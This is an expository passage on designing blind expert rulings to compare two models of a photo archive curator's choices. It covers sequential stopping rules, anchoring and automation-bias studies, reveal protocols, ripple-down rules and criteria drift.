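The archive can split the 200 rulings into ten batches of 20, each with 12 disputed pairs, four agreed pairs and four repeats. The first batch has nothing to repeat, so it can use those four places for other pairs. With small batches, the archive can find problems early, such as a mistyped condition score or an instruction the curator has misread. If it is also choosing pairs to diagnose a fault, it can use the answers from each batch to choose pairs for the next. However, small batches take more preparation and interrupt the curator more often.

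Both models should stay fixed while the archive measures the gap. If the archive refits the choice-derived model after every batch, each of the ten batches measures a different model. A refitted model will also tend to match the rulings used to fit it, so those rulings can't fairly test it. The archive can save the rulings for a refit at the end and set aside some new pairs to test the refitted model.

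Working in batches makes it tempting to stop as soon as one model seems to be winning. An ordinary significance test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if someone checks the result just once. Checking after each of ten equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the rate to nearly 20%. Balachandran's method avoids this by using a range for the gap between the models that stays valid however often anyone checks.

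A simpler rule of the same family needs only a count of wins. After n rulings on randomly drawn disputes, with s for the choice-derived model, compute

W = 2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, s))

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. If the models are equally good, the chance that W will ever reach 20 is at most 5%, even if the archive checks after every ruling. With 39 wins out of 60, W is only 2.4, so the archive should continue. With 78 out of 120 it is about 26, which is enough to stop. A larger difference would show up sooner, since 20 wins in the first 25 rulings would bring W to 24. Ties can be left out of the count.

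Stopping early usually overestimates the gap between models, because checks tend to stop when chance has favoured the leading one. Balachandran gives ranges that allow for this. The true gap fell outside them in only 0.02% of the test runs, although 5% was permitted, which suggests that narrower ranges, and so fewer labels, might have been enough.

An overall result can also hide opposite results for different kinds of photograph. The choice-derived model might win on street scenes and lose on portraits, in which case the archive should use each model where it is better. To test four kinds separately with the same overall chance of a false alarm, the archive should require W to reach 80 for each kind. It will also need many more rulings, because with only 30 per kind, each win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

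Sometimes no realistic number of rulings will settle the matter. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates how many questions it would take to separate pairs of language models. In one comparison, exactly one of the two models was right on 241 questions, and one model won by a single question. Separating them would take about 2.4 million questions, which the paper treats as out of reach. Likewise, if the curator had sided with the choice-derived model on 61 of the 120 disputes, the gap would be 0.002. Confirming a gap that small from a random sample would take about 14,000 disputed pairs, but the archive has only 1,200.

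The archive therefore needs to decide beforehand how large a gap it will ignore. With a dispute rate of 12% and evenly divided rulings, about 140 rulings are enough to measure the gap to within 0.02 either way, and about 550 to within 0.01. If the gap is too small to matter, the archive can pick a model for other reasons, such as how easily the curator can explain its answers to a donor.

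## Showing a case without suggesting an answer

The curator's rulings on the 120 disputed pairs can show which of the two models is better only if neither model has influenced the curator. Suppose the screen shows the rule-derived model's answer beside each pair, and the curator accepts it without much thought one time in five. The curator would then agree with the choice-derived model on about 62 of the 120 pairs instead of 78, and the archive would conclude that the two models were about equally good.

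Seeing a suggested answer pulls a person's judgment toward it, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. The remedy is a *blind ruling*, which the expert gives before seeing either model's answer or learning why the case was selected.

A screen can suggest an answer in at least six ways. It can show what a model chose, name the source ("your rule says keep A"), or add a confidence figure or an explanation. It can also reveal that the models disagree, always put the same model's choice on the left, or open with an answer already filled in. Most of the controlled evidence is about simply displaying an answer.

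### Experts who saw an answer first

*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports a large trial that tested the influence of a colleague instead of a computer. Doctors who diagnose skin disease under the microscope read the same biopsies twice. According to MDedge, the readings were at least a year apart, and the doctors saw an earlier pathologist's report before the second one. Their diagnoses became more severe after a severe report and milder after a mild one, and some doctors changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The trial included 149 doctors, according to Physician's Briefing in *Prior Diagnoses Influence Dermatopathologists' Interpretations* (2022). A Medical Xpress report of the same title adds that the findings were similar among doctors who had said that prior diagnoses did not influence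 them, so an expert's assurance of independence is no reason to skip blinding.

Suggestions from a computer can have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The correct and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, so these percentages don't show how the radiologists would have done on the same images unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures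 directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. Of the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers caught 71% when unaided and 39% when using the system. Experts can evidently take the absence of a mark as a suggestion too.

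The system's false alarms had no matching effect on the readers. On 14 healthy cases that the system wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when unaided. Only two did with AI, although the system had marked three areas. In both groups of cases the readers raised fewer alarms the second time, so some of the change may have come from a general reluctance to raise alarms rather than from deference to each suggestion.

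Experience may offer some protection. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that senior experts are immune, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues were not.

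Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test of blind rulings in *Who Goes First?*. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists which of 33 findings appeared in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven radiologists saw an AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis. Where the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

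On findings where the reference answers were most reliable, radiologists who saw the AI's output first were more accurate than those who ruled first when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The difference between the groups almost disappeared for findings that needed immediate care. For the rest, radiologists who saw the output first reported 76% of flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who ruled first. If experts take care to judge independently mainly when a mistake could be fatal, a curator choosing between two photographs is unlikely to do so.

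### Suggestions in text annotation

Linguists often label large collections of text by having people correct a program's output. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested this practice in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* with five students who had two months of training and several months of experience in marking the grammar of sentences. They prepared three versions of 360 sentences. For one version, a student annotated each sentence by hand and another student reviewed it. For the other two, students reviewed the output of parsers (programs that work out grammatical structure), with a different parser for each version. The reviewers didn't know where an annotation came from. To prevent passive approval, they had to delete a symbol on each line they approved.

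Both parsers labelled and linked about 82% of words correctly when judged against the handmade annotations. When each was judged against annotations built from its own output, one scored 89% and the other 88%. An archive that asked its curator to correct one model's answers would overrate that model in the same way.

Another student then compared the versions without knowing their sources. This student preferred the handmade version 74% to 85% of the time when a reviewer had approved an analysis that the other parser contradicted, but only 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had produced the approved analysis. Showing an answer did the most harm where the parsers disagreed, and most of the cases the curator will see are disagreements.

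Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, had two people who weren't linguists label parts of speech by hand, then correct a program's labels for the same sentences. With a program that was 82% accurate, the better annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8%, a difference of about a dozen words, while the weaker one improved slightly. With a much more accurate program, the better annotator's accuracy hardly changed, but the mistakes became systematic, repeating the program's tendency to label past participles as adjectives. This is more worrying because errors copied from one model bias a comparison in its favour, while random errors only make the comparison less precise.

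The largest shift appeared in people with no special training. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five workers labelled each excerpt. Without suggestions, the workers' majority labels overlapped with the language model GPT-4's labels by 40%. When workers saw GPT-4's labels, the overlap was 81% to 87%. The number of excerpts labelled with the theme of basing health decisions on data rose from 4 to 19.

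Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions also felt more confident, although they were no faster. When researchers scored GPT-4 against these workers' labels, its average F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds, rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The task had several plausible answers, which probably made the workers easier to sway. Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists still need to be tested.

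### Names, confidence, defaults and position

Crowdworkers who saw the label "Suggested tags" rated the suggestions about as helpful as those who saw "Suggested tags from AI". But "your rule says" is a different kind of label. A curator who sees it might feel bound to be consistent or might want to show some independence from the rule, and the crowdworker experiment can't show which.

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, had four language models vote on nine disputed answers to expert-level questions, first labelled only A and B and then with their sources named. Naming the sources produced a verdict in one case that had lacked one and removed the verdict in another. Saldivar and Slivinski call the effect minimal, and language models are a poor guide to how a curator would react. But hiding the source has no downside, so there is little reason to risk naming it.

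Fogliato and colleagues' data give a rough idea of how much a verdict adds to a confidence figure. The radiologists saw the AI's confidence for every finding, plus a red triangle if it was at least 60%. At that threshold, the rate at which they reported findings jumped by 24 percentage points among those who saw the AI first and by 11 points among those who made their own diagnosis first. The confidence figure alone should have produced a smooth rise. The radiologists who diagnosed first rarely changed their diagnoses after seeing the triangle, so most of their 11-point jump must have another cause, such as real differences between the X-rays. Subtracting those 11 points from the 24 leaves about 13 for the triangle itself.

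Several researchers hope that extra information will reduce anchoring. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns that a map of where the AI found something can make a wrong assessment more convincing. Whichever view is right for everyday work, the curator should not see confidence figures or explanations until after ruling.

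A filled-in answer is an especially strong suggestion. In the crowdworker experiment, unanimous agreement with GPT-4 rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the form opened with GPT-4's labels highlighted. Fogliato and colleagues' form started every finding at "no" in both groups. That saves effort when only 7% of findings are present, but an untouched "no" may mean the radiologist never considered the finding. The curator's form should open blank and require an answer.

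The position of the photographs can favour a model even if the screen shows no answer. Suppose the rule-derived model's choice is always on the left, and the curator is undecided on 20% of pairs and picks the left photograph in 70% of those. The rule-derived model's win rate then rises by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 4 percentage points. Choosing sides at random for each pair turns this bias into noise.

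Telling the curator that a pair is disputed can reveal how each model answered. A curator who knows the stated rule can work out its answer, and then knows that the other model must have chosen the other photograph. It may also make the curator suspect a trick in an easy pair.

| What the screen adds | Experts or trained annotators | Lay annotators |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague's answer | Dermatopathologists moved towards it | Not tested |
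| A program's answer | Radiologists, veterinary radiologists and trained students moved towards it, with wide variation | Crowdworkers moved strongly towards it |
| The name of the source | Not tested | "From AI" made little difference |
| A flag as well as a confidence figure | Veterinary radiologists reported more flagged findings | Not tested |
| A filled-in answer | Not tested separately | Crowdworkers were most often unanimous |
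| A fixed position, or news of a dispute | Not tested | Not tested |

"Not tested" here refers only to the studies above.

### The third reader in medicine

Medical researchers often have two doctors read each case independently and a third settle the differences. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists answered 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, with two oncologists answering each question. They couldn't see each other's answers or anything produced by an AI system. The two oncologists agreed on 326 questions. A senior haematologist settled another 143, and the study excluded the remaining 31, mostly because both oncologists had abstained.

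The haematologist saw both oncologists' answers side by side on screen, with the documents each had selected as evidence and any comments. The haematologist could adopt either answer, give a different one or abstain. If one oncologist had abstained, the haematologist had to verify the other's answer instead of accepting it by default.

Showing the third reader both answers is less one-sided than showing only one, and showing the evidence may keep the reader from overlooking a document. But seeing two answers can still discourage the reader from looking for another. Elmore and colleagues recommend hiding the first opinion if the aim is an independent diagnosis. Showing the answers suited Moll and colleagues, who needed the best available answer to each question, but hiding them suits the archive better because it first needs to know what its curator thinks without help.

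The archive also differs because its two "readers" are both models of the curator, who settles the dispute. The curator may recognise one of the answers as their own rule, and the archive may have no one more senior to consult. Choosing a well-qualified third reader matters in medicine. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* examined 240 skin lesions and found the fewest misclassifications when all three reviewers were subspecialists and every lesion got a second opinion. Even then, diagnoses of some early melanomas varied.

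The haematologist also sorted the disagreements by type. In 39% of the settled cases the two answers were equivalent, and in 36% the difference was clinically unimportant. Only 8% were clinically significant. Some of the archive's disputes will probably be trivial too, so it helps to record the type of each one.

### Free rulings and forced choices

In a *free ruling*, the expert can give any answer, while a forced choice allows only the two models' answers. Suppose the expert is a curator grading damage from 1 to 5, and one model grades it 2 and the other 4. If the choice is forced, a curator who would have answered 3 has to endorse a wrong answer. Forced choices are easy to count, but they hide every case in which both models are wrong.

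For a pair of photographs, the two models' answers already cover both options, so the benefit of a free ruling is that the curator can give answers other than A or B. The curator needs "either" when the photographs are equally worth keeping, "neither" when the archive should keep neither, and "cannot say" when torn or short of information. "Either" and "neither" count as ties. "Cannot say" belongs in a separate count, because treating it as a tie would hide pairs that the curator might settle with more information.

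In the comparison by Saldivar and Slivinski, the judges could vote "ambiguous", and did so in 13 of 36 votes when the sources were hidden. Not all interfaces for collecting feedback on AI systems allow such answers. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes a 2017 interface that offered a tie and "can't tell" as well as the two options, and a later one for chatbot answers that asked people only to choose the better of two.

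### The screens in order

The archive can prepare and run the rulings as follows.

1. Remove both models' answers, their margins and the reason for selection. Check file names, captions and sort order for clues. Leave the photographs and the catalogue information that the curator normally uses.
2. Mix in agreed pairs.
3. Shuffle the pairs and choose at random which photograph goes on the left.
4. Ask the curator to choose A, B, "either", "neither" or "cannot say", with nothing selected in advance.
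5. Ask how confident the curator is, then lock both answers.
6. After the blind rulings are finished, reveal both models' answers and the facts behind them, without saying which model gave which answer.
7. Ask whether the curator would now rule differently. Save the new answer and the reason beside the original, and never overwrite it.

Experts have to record their confidence before they see a suggested answer, because seeing one can raise their confidence, as it did for the crowdworkers. Three levels, such as "sure", "fairly sure" and "guessing", are enough to show whether the answers they later change were mostly guesses.

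Mixing in agreed pairs only partly hides which pairs are disputed. Of the 200 budgeted rulings, only the 40 for the audit of agreed pairs are on undisputed cases, since the repeats are also disputed pairs. A curator who assumed that every pair was disputed would be right 80% of the time, so nobody should tell curators the proportion. Random agreed pairs can also look too easy. If the three features vary independently, one photograph is better on all of them in about a quarter of random pairs, which never happens in a disputed pair. Adding a few hand-picked agreed pairs that involve real trade-offs would hide the disputed pairs better, but the audit must exclude these additions.

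An unusual mix of cases may affect judgement. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) investigated this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using a set of mammograms of which half showed cancer, far more than a screening clinic would see. The curator may likewise rule differently on a list full of hard pairs than on an ordinary day.

Fogliato and colleagues revealed the AI's output after each X-ray, but the archive should wait. After two or three reveals, the curator will know that the models differ over condition and local interest, and later rulings will no longer be blind. A pair the curator will judge twice must also stay unrevealed until after the second ruling. If the archive needs explanations early to fix a fault, it can reveal a finished batch and treat the next batch as not fully blind.

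For A and B, the reveal might read: "One analysis kept A because it is in better condition. Another kept B because it has more local interest." The two sentences should be about equally long and appear in random order. Neutral names such as Model X and Model Y can replace "one analysis" and "another."

### What blinding costs

An expert who can't see a model's answer may miss something the model would have flagged. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more time looking at suspicious areas. In the study of dog X-rays, the AI was right on 94% of findings, compared with about 90% for radiologists who ruled before seeing its answers, so they had good reason to take its advice seriously once they saw it.

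They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after the reveal, or about 5% of those that had differed from the AI's, and 65 of the changes moved towards the AI. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision they have made. Only asking "Do you want to change your answer?" after the reveal will probably recover few missed facts.

Separating facts from answers works better. Before ruling, the curator can see the fact that another archive holds a print of one photograph, as long as the screen gives the same information about both. A recommendation such as "Keep B" is an answer, so the curator must not see it until after ruling. The distinction is harder to maintain in radiology, where a mark on an image shows where to look but also suggests that something is wrong.

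Some facts will still come to light only at the reveal, and the curator is more likely to consider them if asked a specific question, such as "Had you noticed the tear on the back of A?" If the curator then changes the ruling because of the tear, the change reveals a missing fact. If the curator changes it without giving a reason, the change may be anchoring. Either way, the blind ruling stays in the estimate of the accuracy gap, because replacing only the disputed rulings would bring back the bias of discrepant analysis.

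The evidence is mixed on whether blinding takes longer. Fort and Sagot's better annotator needed about 7.5 minutes to annotate ten sentences by hand and 2.5 minutes to correct a good program's output. But the radiologists who ruled before seeing the AI's answer were no slower than the others, with a median of 139 seconds per X-ray against 152. Experts' reluctance to work blind may be a bigger problem. Most of the dermatopathologists preferred to see the earlier diagnosis, and the radiologists who ruled first found the AI less useful. It may help to tell the curator at the start that both answers will appear at the end.

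### A test for leftover anchoring

Blinding can fail without anyone noticing. A file name might reveal a model's answer, or the curator might remember an answer revealed earlier. The archive can measure the effect of such leaks by deliberately showing one model's answer on a few pairs and checking how much the rulings change.

Counting how often the curator agrees with a wrong suggestion doesn't establish whether the suggestion caused the mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, classed a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, but a trainee could have made the same mistake alone. Randomly assigning whether the suggestion is shown deals with this problem because unaided mistakes should be equally common in both groups.

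The archive draws 40 new disputed pairs after the main blind rulings and before the reveal. It tells the curator that some screens will include an answer from an analysis that may be wrong. The screen shows the rule-derived model's answer on 20 randomly chosen pairs and the choice-derived model's answer on the other 20, without naming the source. The archive shuffles these pairs together with a few blind ones. It never invents an answer, and it excludes all 40 rulings when calculating the accuracy gap.

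Suppose the results are these.

| Answer on the screen | Pairs | Curator sides with the rule-derived model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the main blind rulings) | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| Rule-derived model's | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Choice-derived model's | 20 | 5 | 25% |

To interpret them, let a be the chance that the curator simply adopts whatever answer is on the screen, and let b be the chance of siding with the rule-derived model otherwise. Then

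share when the rule-derived answer is shown = a + (1 − a)b

share when the choice-derived answer is shown = (1 − a)b

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the estimated pull, a = 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40, which means the curator adopts the answer on the screen about 40% of the time. The same equations give b = 0.25/0.60, or about 42%, which is reasonably close to the 35% in the blind rulings.

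The standard error of the pull is

√(0.65 × 0.35/20 + 0.25 × 0.75/20) ≈ 0.14

so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.68. If the shown answers had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2.5% of the time. The test is good evidence that this curator is open to suggestion, but it measures the strength of the effect poorly.

The estimate also shows how much a leak could distort the result. If a caption revealed the rule-derived model's answer on 10% of the main pairs, that model's win rate would rise by about 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.65, or 2.6 percentage points. The measured accuracy gap would fall from 0.036 to about 0.030, which the archive could probably tolerate. If every screen revealed that answer, the choice-derived model would win only 39% of disputes, and the archive would pick the wrong model.

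A small test can't prove that a curator is immune to suggestion. Even if the two groups of 20 came out equal, the pull could still be as large as 0.3. Measuring it to within 0.1 would take about 190 pairs in each group, nearly twice the total number of rulings available. A better test that needs fewer rulings uses pairs the curator has already judged blind, as Elmore and colleagues did with their biopsies. The archive shows a randomly chosen model's answer at the second ruling, then compares how often the curator changes their mind when that answer contradicts the first ruling and when it supports it. Some changes will happen anyway, about 15% in this archive, but these should be equally common in both groups.

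## Asking for a ruling, a reason or a corrected rule

If the curator keeps A over B, the reason could be the stated weights or the scanning threshold. If the curator adds "B won't survive scanning", the archive may not need several more pairs to find out which. But the explanation could be wrong, and the archive is running the check because it already doubts the curator's account of the rule.

An expert can give four kinds of answer.

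| Request | What the curator sees | Possible answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare ruling | A and B | "Keep A" | Fits several different rules |
| A ruling with a reason | A and B | "Keep A, because B won't survive scanning" | The reason may not be what decided the case |
| An answer to a general question | The stated rule and a question, such as "Can damage alone rule a photograph out?" | "Yes, if we can't scan it" | The curator has no photograph in view |
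| Approval of a redrafted rule | The old rule beside a new draft | "Fine, but make the limit 0.4" | The draft suggests the answer |

Rulings alone are enough to measure the accuracy gap, but not to repair the rule. One recent study directly compared the other three requests.

### Three formats in a tutoring project

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on a project that labels what tutors do in mathematics sessions, such as giving a hint or praising a student's effort. The project's rules are in a *codebook* that defines 29 such moves. Two experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences had an early version ready in January 2026, then spent six months labelling sessions, discussing their disagreements and revising the codebook.

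The researchers went back to the January codebook and had six language models from different companies apply it to 6,595 tutor utterances. They used vote entropy to select the utterances on which the models disagreed most. The same two experts then helped improve the January codebook in three formats, each covering 12 of the labels.

In the first format, another language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, redrafted the codebook using the disagreements. The experts saw each old entry beside the new one, with the changes highlighted, and could accept, reject or edit them. In the second, the model wrote six questions about each label, and each expert answered 36 questions. They could see the current entry but not the transcripts, the models' labels or the analysis behind the questions. In the third, each expert labelled 60 utterances, shown in their surrounding conversation, and wrote a reason for every label.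 They could not see the models' labels or the label each utterance had been selected for. In the second and third formats, GPT 5.6 Sol then rewrote the codebook from the experts' answers or reasons.

As a test, the six models used each codebook to label 4,032 other utterances that the experts had labelled during their six months of work. The accuracy figures below are averages over eight ways of combining the models' votes. Weighted F1 is the average of the labels' F1 scores, with common labels counting more.

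| Codebook | Entries open to change | Accuracy | Weighted F1 on the ten labels with most disagreement | Average minutes per expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version | None | 53.4% | 0.295 | – |
| AI redraft, no expert | 30 | 53.1% | 0.323 | 0 |
| AI redraft, partly reviewed by experts | 30 | 53.7% | 0.346 | 53 |
| Answers to questions, best variant | 25 | 60.5% | 0.526 | 179 |
| Labels with reasons | 24 | 64.9% | 0.568 | 169 |
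| Experts' own six-month revision | 30 | 57.8% | 0.429 | Not comparable |

Labels with reasons gave the best results, and most of the improvement was on the labels that had caused the most disagreement. On the ten labels with the least disagreement, weighted F1 rose only from 0.660 to 0.727.

Reviewing drafts was quick, but the experts' review raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points over the unreviewed redraft. A variant that kept the original text for every label the experts hadn't reviewed scored 52.0%, below the initial codebook. He et al. suggest that a model drafting a rule for a borderline case can only guess which side the experts would put it on. The reviewer then starts from a plausible guess, and the evidence on anchoring gives little reason to expect them to notice when it is wrong.

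The results for questions depended heavily on how the answers were used. All four variants used the same 72 answers, but accuracy ranged from 55.2% to 60.5%. It was lowest when the model received the answers with the raw disagreements, and higher when it received a summary of the recurring ambiguities instead. It was highest when the model could also correct other labels that the experts had mentioned in passing. The gap between the worst and best variants is larger than the gap between the best variant and labels with reasons, so accuracy depended on more than the format of the request.

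### What the tutoring study leaves open

The study had no group of labels without reasons, so some or all of the third format's advantage could have come from the 120 labels themselves. It also had no group of randomly chosen utterances, so the results don't establish that picking cases by disagreement was a better use of the experts' time than picking them at random. In a separate analysis of 825 utterances, models were less accurate where they disagreed more, but hard cases are not necessarily the most instructive.

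Only two experts took part, and both worked through the formats in the same order, with labels and reasons last. Some carry-over was likely, even though the formats were one to two weeks apart and the researchers gave each expert different target labels each time. One expert was "amazed at how deeply the questions made me think", and the other said the quality of their responses changed as they worked. Some of that thinking may have influenced the reasons they wrote afterwards.

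The comparison with the six-month revision needs particular care. Each expert estimated that the whole project had taken about 300 hours, and they had already learned from that work when they spent three hours labelling with reasons. A newcomer to the task might do much worse. The test also favoured text that language models can follow easily, whereas the experts had written for people. Style alone can't explain the result, because the redraft with no expert input had the same advantage and didn't help, but style may still have mattered once the content was right.

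The archive's situation also differs from that of the six models, which disagreed over how to read a single set of written rules. Clearer wording would resolve that kind of disagreement, but it wouldn't help a curator whose rule is already clear and doesn't describe what they do.

The experts' opinions of the formats are a poor guide to which one works. Both experts gave questions the top mark for expected accuracy, slightly ahead of labels with reasons. They also gave questions 7 out of 7 for mental effort, compared with an average of 3.5 for labels with reasons, and 7 out of 7 for revealing distinctions they hadn't considered. A few general questions may therefore be worth asking for the curator's own benefit. The questions from He and colleagues covered the core of each label, what it requires, what it excludes, where it borders neighbouring labels, how it applies to mixed cases and how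 to handle unusual ones. An equivalent question for local interest might be whether a famous building counts if every archive in the country has a picture of it.

Giving reasons takes time. The experts averaged 2.8 minutes per utterance, so 200 rulings at that pace would take more than nine hours. Thirty would take about 85 minutes, which is a more realistic request. An instruction that the researchers gave to GPT 5.6 Sol is also worth copying. The model had to base every new criterion on a reason that an expert had written, and list which reasons supported each change. If the archive does the same, anyone can later trace a line in the rule to the photographs that prompted it.

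### Ripple-down rules

An older method, *ripple-down rules*, gets a corrected rule from an expert without asking for a general explanation. Researchers developed it for expert systems, programs that apply an expert's knowledge as if-then rules. Finlayson and Compton (2004), in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*, explain how it works. The program starts with one default rule that covers every case. It stores each later rule with its *cornerstone case*, the case that prompted someone to add the rule. When the program gets a new case wrong, the correction goes as follows.

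1. The program finds the last rule that applied to the new case.
2. It shows the expert the new case beside that rule's cornerstone case.
3. The expert gives the right answer and picks a feature that the new case has and the cornerstone case lacks.
4. The program adds an exception to the old rule, with that feature as its condition, and stores the new case as the exception's cornerstone.

The cornerstone case lacks the chosen feature, so the exception can't change the answer for that case. The expert only has to say how the two cases differ, and the program determines where the new rule belongs.

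In the archive, a case is a pair of photographs. Take the pairs J, K and J, L, which are all equally rare, and suppose the default rule is to keep whichever photograph has the higher score on the stated weights. The curator keeps J over K, as the rule predicts, so that pair can serve as the cornerstone. The curator then keeps L over J, which the rule gets wrong. The screen shows the two pairs together, and the only difference is that K scores 0.35 for condition and L scores 0.45. The curator says that L can be scanned and K can't. The rule becomes:

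Keep the photograph with the higher stated score (cornerstone: J, K),

The exception is that if the two are equally rare and both score at least 0.4 for condition, the one with more local interest is kept (cornerstone: J, L).

This also gives the same results as the threshold for the pairs (A, B) and (J, M). The curator had to supply the figure of 0.4, because the two pairs show only that the limit lies between 0.35 and 0.45.

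The pairs J, K and J, L are unusually easy to compare because only one score changes. Two pairs from a real collection will differ in many ways. If J, K were portraits and J, L were street scenes, the curator could say "these are street scenes", and the program would accept that too. Ripple-down rules ensure that a new condition separates the stored cases, but they can't establish that the expert cares about it.

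Later versions make a careless choice harder by comparing the new case with several cornerstones. Kang, Preston and Compton describe one such version in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. The expert first picks a difference between the new case and one cornerstone as a condition for the rule. The program drops every other cornerstone that this condition excludes, then shows the expert one of those that remain, and the process repeats until none are left. Sometimes no single feature separates the new case from all the cornerstones, so the rule needs two or three conditions.

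Kang and colleagues tested this method on three data sets with simulated experts, which were sets of rules that a learning program had produced. A simulated expert that used only one relevant condition from those rules at a time built a system about as accurate as the learning program's. One that picked differences at random did worse. So an expert's explanation can be incomplete, but it has to be relevant. Unlike any human curator, the simulated experts were perfectly consistent.

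The method has a long record of practical use. An expert built PEIRS, a medical system that adds comments to pathology reports, without a programmer's help after the initial set-up. It went into routine use with about 200 rules and grew to about 1,800. Finlayson and Compton relay a report from a company that sells such systems that one customer had about 10,000 rules and that pathologists needed at most a few minutes to add each one. This is good evidence that busy experts will put up with the method, though a vendor's account is weaker evidence of accuracy.

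Ripple-down rules are better suited to adding exceptions and limits than to correcting weights. If the curator has overstated the importance of condition, the program will accumulate exceptions, each correct for its own pair, when reducing the weight of condition from 30 points to 15 would fix most of those pairs. A run of exceptions that all favour the same feature is a sign that the weights are wrong.

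### Criteria that shift during the work

Everything so far assumes that the curator's standards stay the same while the archive asks about them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that people's standards can change as they apply them. Nine practitioners who build software with language models spent up to 40 minutes with a tool for checking a model's output. Most checked output from the task provided, picking out well-known people and organisations from tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad and listed the criteria a good output should meet.

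The participants' criteria changed as they saw more outputs, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted new criteria after seeing kinds of mistake they hadn't thought of, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them, for example, had required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they decided it was enough if most were. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Several went back and changed earlier marks.

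One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks. Asking for reasons could encourage this. A curator who has just written that condition matters more than local interest may decide the next close pair to match, which would inflate the rule-derived model's win count. The archive should therefore finish the rulings that measure the accuracy gap before it asks for any reasons, and collect the reasons on separate pairs.

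Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the participants were adapting them to the model's outputs. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong. But the participants were inventing standards for a task that was new to them, and a curator with 20 years of practice may have less left to discover.

Later studies partly support this. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people wrote criteria for a chatbot's answers, first from the request alone and then after reading three answers. In the second stage, both the experts and the lay people changed their criteria, moving towards features that happened to appear in those answers. However, the researchers had asked everyone to refine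 or add criteria at that stage, so some change was inevitable. The experts often wrote their specialist criteria, such as limits on added sugar, before seeing any answers.

*Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) followed 15 people at one company through successive rounds of evaluation and found that some made their criteria more general as they went. By contrast, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) reports that experts in teaching made no major structural changes to their criteria after trying out the chatbot they were assessing. Neither study shows how much an established expert's standards change over a few hundred rulings.

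Szymanski and colleagues also warn that language models asked to refine criteria may fit them too closely to flawed answers. A person could do the same. After judging 120 disputed pairs, most of which involved a trade-off between damage and local interest, a curator may come to see damage as central to the job, although it rarely decides an ordinary choice.

The repeated pairs offer a simple test for drift. In the earlier example, the curator changed their mind on six of 40. If these changes were slips, each should be equally likely to go towards either model, and all six would go the same way only about 3% of the time. Six changes towards the choice-derived model would therefore suggest that the curator's standards had moved, while a split of three and three would look like ordinary noise. It also helps to date every ruling and have the curator restate the 100 points at the end, without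 looking at the first set.
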